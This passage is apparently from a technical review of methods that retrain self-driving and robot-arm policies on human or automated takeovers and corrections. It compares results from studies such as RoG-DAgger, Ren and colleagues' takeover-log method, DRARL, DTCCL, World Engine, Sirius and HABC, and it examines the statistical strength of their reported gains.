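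The test counts only the first time a trigger fired, and some early firings may have responded to a different danger. These limitations make it harder to explain the last column, which shows that with the triggers from TakeAD and TakeVLA, the program would have taken over on most drives that ended without a crash. The program therefore produces unnecessary takeovers, as human drivers do. These takeovers also leave the policy with less to learn from, as over-eager supervisors did in the simulations of Expert Intervention Learning.

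The program's corrections were often inadequate too. Zhong and colleagues took 7,226 moments from the last second before a crash and calculated whether the car would still have crashed if it had followed PDM-Lite's plan from there. It would have in 45% of them. PDM-Lite reacts to danger mainly by braking along its planned path, even when only a swerve would help. The calculation assumes that other road users don't react, so the true figure may be lower.

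Their own system, RoG-DAgger, waits to take over until braking is no longer enough, and it also considers swerves. For the moments before a crash, it gives the policy a specific path to copy instead of a sentence. It reached a success rate of 73.3%, compared with 67.4% for their re-creation of TakeVLA without the practice scenes. The re-creation did no better when it was given the improved expert but kept its old triggers, which suggests that the timing of the takeovers mattered more than the quality of the corrections. Leaving out the data from before the takeover lowered RoG-DAgger's success rate by 5.6 percentage points.

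### People at the controls

Researchers had people guide driving policies before automated experts became common. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, had 40 participants guide a reinforcement learning policy in a simulator with a real steering wheel. The policy imitated a participant's action only if it estimated that the action was better than its own, and it imitated less as training went on. It learned faster than it did without help. Wu and colleagues conclude that participants needed no particular skill, because the difference in results between proficient and less proficient participants wasn't statistically significant. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, since the average reward was −0.21 with the proficient group and −0.48 with the other, and a larger experiment might well have confirmed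 the gap.

In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference between experienced and inexperienced drivers in the CARLA simulator. People corrected three existing driving policies from a keyboard, and a small network learned both their actions and when they were likely to take over. On long routes, the best policy's driving score rose from 27.0 to 35.6 with experienced drivers and to 34.5 with inexperienced ones. Most corrections dealt with obvious errors at turns and junctions, which requires little expertise.

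The amount of data mattered more. With only 1,500 frames of human control, the policy scored slightly worse on long routes than with none, possibly because the network couldn't yet predict when a takeover was due. Shi and colleagues also report fewer traffic violations, but the infraction scores of all three policies got worse on the long routes. The cars completed more of each route after training, so they had more opportunities to break a rule.

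*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) dealt with late takeovers by replaying the scene. Whenever the policy crashed or got stuck, a safety driver went through the same situation in a virtual-reality headset and took over when it became dangerous. The system recorded the driver's actions, where they were looking and what the policy had been doing, then trained the policy on this data with DPO. The policy's driving score rose from 53.3 to 72.2 and its success rate from 20% to 50%. But the test used only Dev10, a small subset of Bench2Drive. If that means ten routes, as the name suggests, the policy completed three more than before. Fang and colleagues also compared this result with other methods' results on the full test, which is weak evidence that any one method is better.

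In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), five students with driving licences watched a simulated car with its predicted path for the next second drawn on the road. Seeing the path helped them to take over earlier, using a gamepad, if it looked unsafe. The method assumes that the student would also have preferred the same correction at the next few points on the predicted path, which the car never reached. It trains on both the correction and these assumed preferences.

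How many points to include is a compromise. Cai and colleagues show that the trained policy falls short of the human by at most an amount of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error. Looking further ahead makes $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ smaller, because the data then cover more of the situations the policy will get into. It makes $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ larger, because a swerve that is right now may be wrong half a second later. In their tests, the best choice was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

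After 12 minutes of training, during which a student was in control 29% of the time, the policy completed 76% of its test drives. The best of the other methods completed 46%, and the students completed 95%.

Cai and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a neural network in place of the students. Although the network drove worse than the students, with a success rate of 83%, all six rival methods that learn from a supervisor's interventions did better with the network. One of them, HACO, reached 36% with the network, compared with 11% with the students. Expert Intervention Learning, which had learned faster than its alternatives in its inventors' simulations, reached 11% with the network and only 1% with the students.

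The experiment doesn't show why the methods did worse with students than with the network. The network took over according to a fixed rule and presumably drove more consistently, while the students decided for themselves when to take over. With most of the methods, the students also controlled the car for a larger share of the time, so the policy got less experience of its own driving. Five students are a small sample, but this is the most direct evidence in these studies that results with an automated expert overstate what the same method would achieve with people.

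### What carries over to the road

PDM-Lite is never distracted, needs no time to react, applies the same standard on every route and records its reasons. Real drivers have none of these advantages, and Ren and colleagues, who use takeovers from real drivers, assume that those takeovers are imperfect. The gains of TakeAD and TakeVLA are therefore probably close to the most these methods could achieve with the same number of real takeovers.

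TakeAD's preference training should transfer to real cars better than TakeVLA's warnings. The preference training needs only the driver's action and the action the policy intended, and a car can log both. The warnings need the reason for the takeover. Tesla drivers who tap any option to clear the on-screen question don't give their reason, so an engineer or another model would have to infer it from the clip.

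Real drivers have one advantage over PDM-Lite as teachers, which is that they don't react to pedestrians they can't see. PDM-Lite can brake for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a van, so a policy that copies it learns to brake without any cause its cameras can detect. Gao and colleagues think this mismatch between what the expert and the policy can see is why TakeVLA's gains shrank in later rounds. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their expert to road users within the camera's field of view, the policy it trained drove slightly better.

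Human drivers have to be careful about what they can't see. In one of CoReVLA's scenes, the safety driver slowed down on reaching roadside bushes, before a pedestrian stepped out from them into view. After training, the policy also slowed down in a Bench2Drive scene where a stopped car hid a pedestrian. PDM-Lite can't teach this habit because it would have no reason to slow down for bushes with nobody behind them.

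The tests also resemble the training. TakeAD and TakeVLA train and test on separate routes, but both sets of routes come from the same simulator and share many kinds of situation. *OPTED* warns that training on large numbers of simulated camera images can make a policy fit the simulator instead of the road. Zhong and colleagues tested their imitation of TakeVLA on Fail2Drive, which alters objects and situations. It completed 58% of the unfamiliar scenarios and 72% of the familiar ones, while SimLingo completed 55% and 79%. The two policies were built on different language models, which may explain some of the difference. RoG-DAgger, which uses the same language model as the imitation, completed 63% and 80%.

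## Retraining driving models on takeover logs from the road

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), one of the earliest attempts to train on real disengagements, used a small wheeled robot that drove along pavements. A person followed it with a remote control. When the robot hit something or strayed into the street or a driveway, the person switched off its autonomy, put it back on the pavement and let it continue. The dataset contained 1,926 of these disengagements over 17.4 km, about one every nine metres. A neural network learned from them to predict how likely a series of steering commands was to end in a disengagement, and the robot followed the series with the lowest predicted risk. Disengagements were rare in the data, so half of the examples in each training batch were chosen to end in one.

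LaND treats every disengagement as a failure and does not learn from what the person did next. That was reasonable on sidewalks, where the person had three clear rules for stepping in. Drivers have no such rules, and they often take over late or by choice. Anyone who trains a car on their takeovers has to decide which ones reveal a mistake by the policy, when the mistake began and what the car should have done instead.

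### Takeovers from production cars

Ren and colleagues published their study of this problem in November 2026. Most of the work comes from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and one of the two corresponding authors has an address at the Chinese carmaker Changan. They cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* by Haohan Yang and colleagues, for the idea that takeover records can serve as feedback on a model's own driving.

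The cars drove in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some had one laser scanner and others had two, so Ren and colleagues converted the data to a common format. Navigation problems, such as missing a turn, accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. The rest involved braking, traffic lights and other issues. After removing broken recordings, the researchers had 11,162 one-minute clips with about four million usable frames.

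The simplest way to use a clip is to train the model to copy the path the car took. This works badly just before a takeover. Suppose a driver brakes for a sanitation worker. In the six-second path that starts two seconds before the driver brakes, the car drives towards the worker for two seconds and then stops hard. A model that copies this path learns to repeat the mistake and then correct it.

### Moving the correction earlier

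Ren and colleagues therefore create versions of the path in which the driver reacts sooner. Let $p_t(s)$ be the car's position $s$ seconds after moment $t$, measured from where it was at $t$. A training target consists of 60 such positions, a tenth of a second apart. To move the correction earlier by $\Delta$ seconds, they use

$$\tau_\Delta = \{\,p_t(0.1k + \Delta) - p_t(\Delta)\,\}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 60$$

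The method skips the first $\Delta$ seconds of the recording and shifts the rest back to start at the car's current position. It uses five values of $\Delta$, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a worker standing 34 metres ahead. Two seconds later, the driver takes over and brakes at 4 m/s² until the car stops.

| Shift | Braking begins after | Car stops after | Distance left to the worker |
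|---|---|---|---|
| None (the recording) | 2.0 s | 4.5 s | 1.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 4.0 s | 6.5 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 3.5 s | 11.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 16.5 m |
| 2.0 s | 0 s | 2.5 s | 21.5 m |
| 2.5 s | Already under way | 2.0 s | 26.0 m |

Shifting the correction half a second earlier turns a near miss into a reasonable stop, while the longest shifts stop the car much too far away. A careful driver would probably have braked earlier and more gently. Braking at 1.8 m/s² from the start would also leave about 6 metres, but a shifted correction always brakes as hard as the original.

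In the last row, the shifted path starts at 8 m/s, although the car is travelling at 10 m/s. Ren and colleagues accept a shifted path if its initial speed is within 5 m/s of the car's and its heading is within 30 degrees. Otherwise, they replace it with a random variation of the recorded path. These limits are loose, since no car can lose 5 m/s in an instant, but the paths are only candidates that a later step ranks.

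Shifting works less well for steering. At 10 m/s, a turn that starts one second early starts 10 metres early, possibly before the road bends. In two of the study's four typical cases, the right turn at night and the sharply curved ramp, some of the shifted paths left the road.

The other candidates come from the deployed model. For each moment, it supplies its 32 planned paths, and the researchers add three random variants of each by stretching or shrinking it:

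$$\tau' = (1 + \epsilon)\,\tau$$

They draw $\epsilon$ separately for the forward and sideways directions, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. A forward $\epsilon$ of −0.3 shortens a planned path of 40 metres to 28. These paths provide alternatives when the takeover was unnecessary or the shifted correction doesn't fit the road. The recorded path and its five shifted versions bring the total to 134 candidates.

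### Choosing a better target

A second neural network, the scorer, gives each candidate a score $s$ based on the scene. During ordinary driving and after a takeover, it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson has only a tenth of its usual weight, and the scorer incurs an additional penalty:

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde{s}}\big)$$

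Here $s(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average score for the alternatives. If the recorded path scores 2 and the average is 1, the penalty is 1.31. If training lowers the recorded path's score to 0, the penalty falls to 0.31. As in KTO, a single label marks one path as bad without identifying a better one.

The scorer's training data doesn't show whether a takeover was necessary, so the penalty applies to the driving before every takeover, even when the driver was merely impatient. Good driving keeps a high score only if the data includes enough similar driving that nobody interrupted. That seems likely for lane keeping, but less so for a manoeuvre that drivers routinely interrupt unnecessarily.

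The scorer is also imprecise. In a test on human driving without takeovers, the path it scored highest was on average 1.56 metres from the human's over six seconds, compared with 5.00 metres for a random choice and 0.33 metres for the closest candidate. Some of the deviation may be harmless, because a situation often allows more than one good way to drive.

Ren and colleagues limit the damage a bad score can do with a cautious replacement rule:

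$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} \text{best candidate} & \text{if a takeover follows within 6 s and } s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{recorded}} > 0.1 \\ \text{recorded path} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the recorded path scores 1.30 and the best candidate scores 1.38, the recorded path stays as the training target. If the candidate scores 1.45, it replaces the recorded path. The driving model then trains on these targets. For each moment, training moves the closest of the model's 32 paths towards the target and teaches the model to rank that path first. The cars don't need to run the scorer, so the updated model is no slower than the old one.

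### Results in reconstructed takeover scenes

For testing, Ren and colleagues rebuilt 596 takeover scenes that they had kept out of the training data, using a simulator that renders new camera images and laser scans from wherever the model steers the car. Hardware faults spoiled a few runs, which left 587 scenes for the main comparison. The numbers of successful runs below are calculated from the published percentages.

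| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| **All** | **587** | **416 (70.87%)** | **442 (75.30%)** | **479 (81.60%)** |

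Direct imitation improved the model overall but not when another vehicle cut in. Cut-ins leave little time to react, so copying a driver's late reaction may be especially harmful there. The difference was five scenes, though, so it could also be chance.

The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ scenes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points here. If each model had driven its own random set of scenes, the full method's lead would be 10.7 ± 4.8 points over the deployed model and 6.3 ± 4.7 points over direct imitation, with 95% confidence. Direct imitation's gain over the deployed model would be 4.4 ± 5.1 points, so it could be zero.

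These margins are probably too wide, because all the models drove the same scenes. A tighter calculation would require the number of scenes in which two models had different results, which Ren and colleagues don't report. It is plausible that fewer than about 175 scenes changed result in either direction, in which case direct imitation's 26 extra successes would be statistically significant. But none of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs, and the study gives only one result per method.

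The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the random variants of the model's plans, the success rate fell from 81.48% to 73.23% on a slightly different set of 594 scenes, so shifted corrections and unaltered plans were no better than direct imitation. With the variants, the rate was 75.25% using one shifted correction, 75.93% using three and 81.48% using all five. Nearly all of the gain from extra shifts came from adding those of 2 and 2.5 seconds. Perhaps many drivers reacted that late, but such an uneven pattern could also be partly luck. Increasing the number of variants to five per plan lowered the rate to 78.62%. Ren and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmark as the main result, which may make the best setting look slightly better than it is.

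In ten batches of training data, the scorer replaced 34.39% of the targets in the six seconds before a takeover. This rate counts moments, not takeovers, so it doesn't show what share of takeovers were late. When the researchers dropped the six-second limit and the 0.1 margin, the replacement rate rose to 77.87% and the success rate fell from 81.39% to 79.36%. The drop amounts to 12 of 591 scenes, too few to show that the two restrictions helped. When the researchers instead used preference pairs in the style of TakeAD, which treat the recorded path as the better one, the success rate was 76.31%.

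### What counts as success

A run succeeds if it passes a set of automated checks, including that the model's output is valid and that the car doesn't hit a road user, an obstacle or a kerb. The checks that Ren and colleagues list don't cover navigation, the most common cause of takeovers in their data. A car that misses its turn or stops and waits can still pass these checks.

In the simulation, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, which can make the updated car look worse or better than it would on the road. If the updated car brakes early, the car behind doesn't slow down and may hit it. If an oncoming driver gave way in the recording, they give way again, even if the updated car's behavior would have made them drive on.

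The scenes all come from takeovers, so a success rate of 70.87% doesn't mean the deployed car fails on 29% of its trips. The increase to 81.60% also doesn't measure how much safer the car would be on the road. Ren and colleagues did not report testing the updated model on the road or in ordinary driving.

### Inferring why the driver took over

Instead of letting a scorer sort good driving from bad, engineers can try to identify the needless takeovers and discard them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, do this for disengagements from test drives in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their starting point is that a policy is most likely to fail when another road user does something that was rare in its training data. For each disengagement, their method works as follows:

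1. A prediction model, trained on the policy's past driving, generates 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second ahead.
2. The method compares these with where the road user actually went. If a position that far from the predictions had a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as unfamiliar.
3. Searching back from the disengagement to the start of the recording, it finds each road user's first unfamiliar move. It treats that move as the start of the reason for the takeover.
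4. If nobody did anything unfamiliar, it classes the disengagement as casual and discards it.

In one case, the prediction model predicted that a pedestrian would let the car pass, but the pedestrian sped up. The problem that led to the takeover therefore began at that moment, before the driver reacted.

To test step 4, Zhou and colleagues took 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each one as a casual driver takeover. The method correctly found no reason for the takeover in 92.5% of them. When the researchers assumed that only road users within 20 metres can cause a takeover, the figure rose to 99.7%. They also tested takeovers that the driving policy hadn't caused, using rubbish on the road that the car's perception system had missed. A program that detected the rubbish acted as the driver and stopped the car. The method correctly found no policy-related reason in 568 of 600 frames,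 or 94.7%.

These are error rates for single frames, but a ten-second takeover recording with frames half a second apart has 20. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 7.5% per frame would produce at least one false alarm in 79% of casual takeovers, compared with about 6% at a rate of 0.3%. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so 79% is too high, but the method clearly depends on the 20-metre rule. At 60 km/h, a car covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, so the rule could exclude a vehicle that started to cut in further ahead.

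The tests also don't show how often the method discards a real policy failure. If a car missed a turn or headed for the kerb on a ramp while everyone around it behaved normally, DRARL would class the resulting takeover as casual. It would probably discard many useful clips from Ren and colleagues' data, where over a third of the takeovers concerned navigation.

DRARL uses the inferred reason for each disengagement it keeps to rebuild the scene in the CARLA simulator, then retrains the policy there by reinforcement learning. In some runs the other road user repeats the unfamiliar behaviour, and in others it follows an ordinary behaviour model, so the policy doesn't learn to expect every cyclist to dash across the road. Zhou and colleagues trained on fewer than 5% of the cases in each of two groups of 100, then tested on all of them.

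| Training | Crossing cyclist or pedestrian: passed / collided / stuck | Vehicle cutting in: passed / collided / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of the recording | 55% / 45% / 0% | 58% / 42% / 0% |
| Random starting point for the reason | 49% / 12% / 39% | 50% / 35% / 15% |
| DRARL | 82% / 0% / 18% | 81% / 6% / 13% |

The policy hardly improved when the researchers assumed that the reason for a takeover began at the takeover itself. This supports the idea behind shifting corrections, that training has to change what happens before the driver acts. Placing the start as early as possible wasn't best either.

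Zhou and colleagues say that their method, DRARL, prevents the policy from becoming too cautious. The DRARL policy got stuck less often than the policy with a random starting point, but the policy trained on exact replays never got stuck. DRARL prevented many collisions, but it also made the policy sometimes fail to proceed.

### Replaying takeovers on bus routes

Another way to identify a needless takeover is to let the policy drive the same scene again. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *DTCCL* for autonomous buses on fixed city routes. Their system logs a disengagement when 20 frames of manual driving follow 30 frames of autonomous driving, which excludes flickers in the signal. They reconstructed every logged disengagement in a simulator and kept the 756 cases in which the original policy consistently failed.

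This filter can catch failures that DRARL would miss. In one case, a bus correctly detected a red light but planned to drive through it, a failure that didn't require unusual behavior from any road user. But the filter depends on the simulator to reproduce the failure, and it discards takeovers in which the bus would have been safe but uncomfortable for its passengers.

With so few cases, a policy can easily memorise them. Yang and colleagues therefore generate a safe and an unsafe variant of each. For the safe variant, they slightly change the bus's position or speed, or remove vehicles that don't affect it. For the unsafe one, they might put a braking vehicle in front of the bus. The policy's network turns each scene into a list of numbers, and training lowers the loss

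$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau} + e^{\,\text{sim}(z, z^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the lists for the original scene, the safe variant and the unsafe variant. The function $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls as the network makes the original scene's list more similar to the safe variant's and less similar to the unsafe variant's. At the same time, the policy learns to imitate the human corrections.

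On more than 2,500 simulated takeover scenes, the policy's overall driving score was 44.56 out of 100 before retraining, 51.53 after direct imitation of the corrections, and 69.66 after DTCCL. Yang and colleagues report this as a 48.6% improvement, but calculated from their scores, the gain is 56% over the original policy and 35% over direct imitation.

Retraining improved the collision score much less than the overall score. The share of scenes without a collision rose from 94.61% to 96.48%. The scores for time-to-collision and progress nearly doubled, meaning the retrained bus kept larger margins and got further along its route, but its comfort score fell slightly. Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether the test scenes include the 756 training cases. If they do, the improvement on new situations is probably smaller.

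### Finding failures without a takeover

A carmaker can also look for failures without relying on drivers. *World Engine* (2026) describes a method that runs a driving model through recordings of ordinary traffic and flags every scene in which the model's plan would make the car hit something or leave the road. The method then rebuilds these scenes, varies how the other vehicles behave and trains the model in them by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on safety, comfort and progress.

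This avoids the problem of late and needless takeovers, but it also loses information that drivers could provide. The reward contains only what engineers thought to include, so the model doesn't learn that people dislike an abrupt but safe manoeuvre. It also can't find kinds of failure that never appear in the recordings.

The researchers tested the method on the development version of Huawei's driver-assistance system, which they had trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in scenes. In 1,206 scenes with other rare interactions, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%. Without the collision counts, it is hard to judge how much of the improvement could be due to chance.

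*World Engine* also reports a road test in Shanghai. The retrained model drove about 200 km without an intervention, whereas the original model needed one after it failed to react to a vehicle merging into its lane. This is weak evidence of an improvement on the road. If both models needed an intervention every 200 km on average, each would have a 37% chance of completing the distance without one.

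### Why retraining can damage ordinary driving

Takeovers and near-crashes are a small and unusual part of driving. A neural network uses the same parameters for ordinary scenes as for rare ones, so a change that makes a car brake sooner for a cyclist who darts into the road may also make it brake for one waiting at the kerb. If the new training data contain few waiting cyclists, the training does little to prevent this. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills "forgetting".

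In an extreme case, Li and colleagues retrained one of their planners on seven groups of recordings, one after another. The planner scored 0.823 out of 1 in closed-loop evaluation before retraining and kept most of its skill through the first six groups, but its score fell to 0.318 after the last, labelled "stationary". When they reversed the order, putting the "stationary" group first, the planner finished at 0.776.

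Freezing most of a model is not enough to prevent forgetting. This model forgot even though the researchers froze the original network and trained only small added modules, equal to 0.6% of its size. Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the training data, worked much better here. With 512 examples from each earlier group, the final score was 0.828, about the same as before retraining. Even with replay, the other planner scored lower after retraining than before, although the difference could be due to chance.

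Even slight forgetting of ordinary driving can cancel out the benefit of an update. Suppose one manoeuvre in 1,000 is difficult, and the car fails in 29% of those but in only one of every 100,000 ordinary ones. In a million manoeuvres, it fails about 290 times in difficult manoeuvres and 10 times in ordinary ones. An update that cuts the failure rate in difficult manoeuvres to 18% prevents 110 failures. But if the update also raised the failure rate in ordinary ones to one in 8,300, it would add about 110 failures, and the car would fail as often as before. Tests on takeover scenes would miss this rise because they include no ordinary manoeuvres, and testers would need many thousands of those to detect it.

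The studies differ both in how they try to prevent forgetting and in whether they check for it:

| Study | Protection against forgetting | Reported test of ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Changes targets only shortly before takeovers and only for a clearly better score; retrains only the part of the model that plans and ranks paths | None for the retrained model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Discards casual takeovers; lets other road users behave normally in some training runs | Milder versions of the two training situations |
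| Yang and colleagues | Penalises departures from the previous policy; keeps the old policy if the new one fails tests on normal or takeover scenes | Part of the release process, but no results |
| *World Engine* | Penalises departures from the original policy; mixes five ordinary clips with each generated one | 10,986 common scenes |

The penalty in *World Engine* uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training maximises

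$$\text{reward} - \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

If the old policy chose to drive on with a probability of 0.9 and to brake with a probability of 0.1, and the new one gives each a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.51. If the policy doesn't change, the divergence is zero. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much extra reward a change must bring to outweigh the penalty. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so a high $\lambda$ also slows down the corrections that the engineers want.

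In the 10,986 common scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and collisions with stationary objects fell by 20.0%. This is the best evidence in these studies that retraining on rare failures need not make ordinary driving worse, at least in simulation.

In a smaller experiment with public driving data, less suitable training reduced failures in rare scenes but made the model worse in other ways. The original model completed 73.66% of the rare scenes without crashing or leaving the road. After training on synthetic replays of rare scenes, it completed 87.20%, but its score for planning in common scenes fell from 85.64 to 82.61. Its progress score in the rare scenes also fell, from 46.71 to 32.49, apparently because it had learned to avoid some crashes by not driving as far. With the full method, in which the model drove through the varied scenes itself, 88.89% of the runs succeeded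 and neither of the other scores fell.

Repeated updates are harder. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* reports that training on more data doesn't always improve a driving policy, and proposes a technique designed to ensure that further training never makes it worse. Engineers can't easily avoid the problem by writing a rule for each failure, because these rules may conflict with other driving functions, as Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, a forerunner of DRARL.

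According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most methods still use feedback as a fixed dataset for a single stage of training. When the World Engine researchers retrained their smaller model several times, it tended to become unstable. They suspect that the model, with 58 million parameters, had too little capacity to absorb new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned. Ren and colleagues retrained a model with about 140 million parameters, but their results come from a single round.

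## Robot experiments with human corrections

A robot arm can attempt the same task fifty times in an afternoon, and dropping a gear does little harm. Robotics researchers can therefore collect corrections, retrain the policy and test it on the real robot over several rounds, whereas most of the driving studies tested their retrained models only in simulation. The robot recordings have the same problem as takeover clips, in that both mix good and bad steps.

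### Sirius: four kinds of step

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used method for sorting the recorded steps. In its system, Sirius, a person watches the robot arm work and takes over with a 3D mouse when it goes wrong. Software then labels each step as a demonstration, correction, pre-intervention step or other robot action. The pre-intervention class covers the last 15 robot steps before each intervention, or about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time.

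The policy learns by imitation, but each step counts according to the weight of its class $c$:

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of the data that belongs to the class, and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Sirius gives corrections half of the total and pre-intervention steps nothing. Demonstrations keep their original share, and other robot actions take up the rest. For 1,000 recorded steps with four interventions, the weights could look like this:

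| Class | Steps | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-intervention steps | 60 | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 640 | 64% | 30% | 0.47 |

One step of a correction then counts as much as ten or eleven ordinary robot steps. The formula works only if demonstrations make up less than half of the data, because otherwise no share is left for the robot's own actions.

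Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than those of earlier methods. Each real result comes from one training run and 32 trials, with a single operator providing all the corrections. With 32 trials, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the size of the real-robot gain is uncertain.

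In simulation, the policy got worse when the researchers removed the special treatment of any one class, or when corrections made up much more or less than half of the training. They also tried limiting storage to 500 recorded attempts, although one task had produced more than 3,000. Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and cut training time by about half. This may work poorly for a fleet whose policy handles many tasks, because recordings of uneventful work also help prevent forgetting.

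### Learning to avoid the steps before an intervention

Giving a mistake zero weight stops the policy from copying it but doesn't teach the policy to avoid it. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) label the ten robot steps before each intervention as undesirable and all other steps as desirable, then train the policy to make the undesirable steps less likely. They use the loss from KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each action.

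Xia and colleagues mainly used OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model. It builds its movements from a fixed set of numbered values and gives each one a probability, which KTO requires. A drawback of these probabilities is that if the model picks the wrong value, the loss doesn't depend on whether the arm ends up a millimetre or ten centimetres off target.

To correct for this, they measure the distance between the policy's movement and the recorded one, and divide it by the total for the training batch to get $w$. The weights in KTO's loss then become

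$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w} \quad \text{(desirable)}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w} \quad \text{(undesirable)}$$

where $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ are constants. With both set to 2, a correction far from what the policy would do ($w = 0.4$) has a weight of 0.55, and one it already nearly matches ($w = 0.05$) has a weight of 0.10. For undesirable steps the order is reversed. A mistake the policy is about to repeat has a weight of 0.90, and one it has already moved away from has 0.45.

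On four simulated tasks, retraining with distance-weighted KTO raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 48%. KTO without the distance weights reached 43.5%, while the weighting from Sirius gave 39.5%, slightly less than no retraining. The published percentages suggest 50 trials per task. If so, the 7.5-point gain has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be due to chance.

After learning from 20 recorded attempts with corrections, a real robot fitted a square part onto a stick in 17 of 20 trials, up from 13. The improvement was clearer in 60 trials with a moved stick, a different tablecloth or a stick of another colour, where successes rose from 12 to 28.

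Xia and colleagues also checked for forgetting. They retrained the policy on altered versions of three simulated tasks, then tested it on the original versions, where it had succeeded 39.3% of the time before retraining. Plain imitation lowered the success rate to 30.7% and the Sirius weighting lowered it to 28.0%, while their method raised it to 45.3%. They attribute the difference partly to the term in KTO's loss that limits how far the new policy can move from the old one.

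### Credit for a rescued task

A robot closing a pencil pouch might fail to grip the zip. If a person takes over, grips it and hands back control, the robot may then close the pouch, and the log records the whole attempt as a success. Training that credits this success to every step reinforces the failed grip. If the robot instead dropped the pouch at the end, the same approach would penalise the person's correction.

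*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels only the robot's steps after the last intervention with the attempt's outcome. The policy still imitates the correction. When nobody intervenes, the outcome applies to the whole attempt. The rule needs only a reliable log of who was in control, but it wastes some information, because a small correction near the end leaves all the robot's good work before it without a label.

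Within the labelled part, some steps still contribute more than others. The method, called HABC, therefore trains one network output to estimate the probability $p$ that the robot will succeed from its current situation, and another to estimate how many more steps it will need. For successful attempts, each step then gets the weight

$$g = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\big)$$

before a final rescaling. $A_v$ is the change in the log-odds of success over that step. $A_e$ is the reduction in the number of steps still needed, minus the one step just taken. The weight depends mostly on the chance of success when failure is likely and mostly on speed when success is likely. A step that raises the chance of success from 20% to 50% at a normal pace gets a weight of about 1.8. If the chance is steady at 90% and the robot fumbles without getting any closer to finishing, the weight is about 0.28.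 Failed attempts help to train the estimate of $p$, but the policy doesn't imitate them.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks for a two-armed robot, starting from 200 demonstrations of each. Every round added 100 attempts, and a person rescued about half of those that were failing. The table gives the success rates, each from 50 trials.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC after the first three rounds | Best version after further rounds |
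|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and put a bottle in it | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Put three items in a bag and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison between methods because they all had the same training budget at that stage. HABC did best on all three tasks, although on the drawstring bag it initially improved only from 6 to 11 successes.

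With 50 trials, a 92% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. Picking the best of several versions can also make a result look better than it is. If five versions each had a true success rate of 85%, the best result among them would average about 91%. The rises from 36%, 44% and 12% are too large for this to explain.

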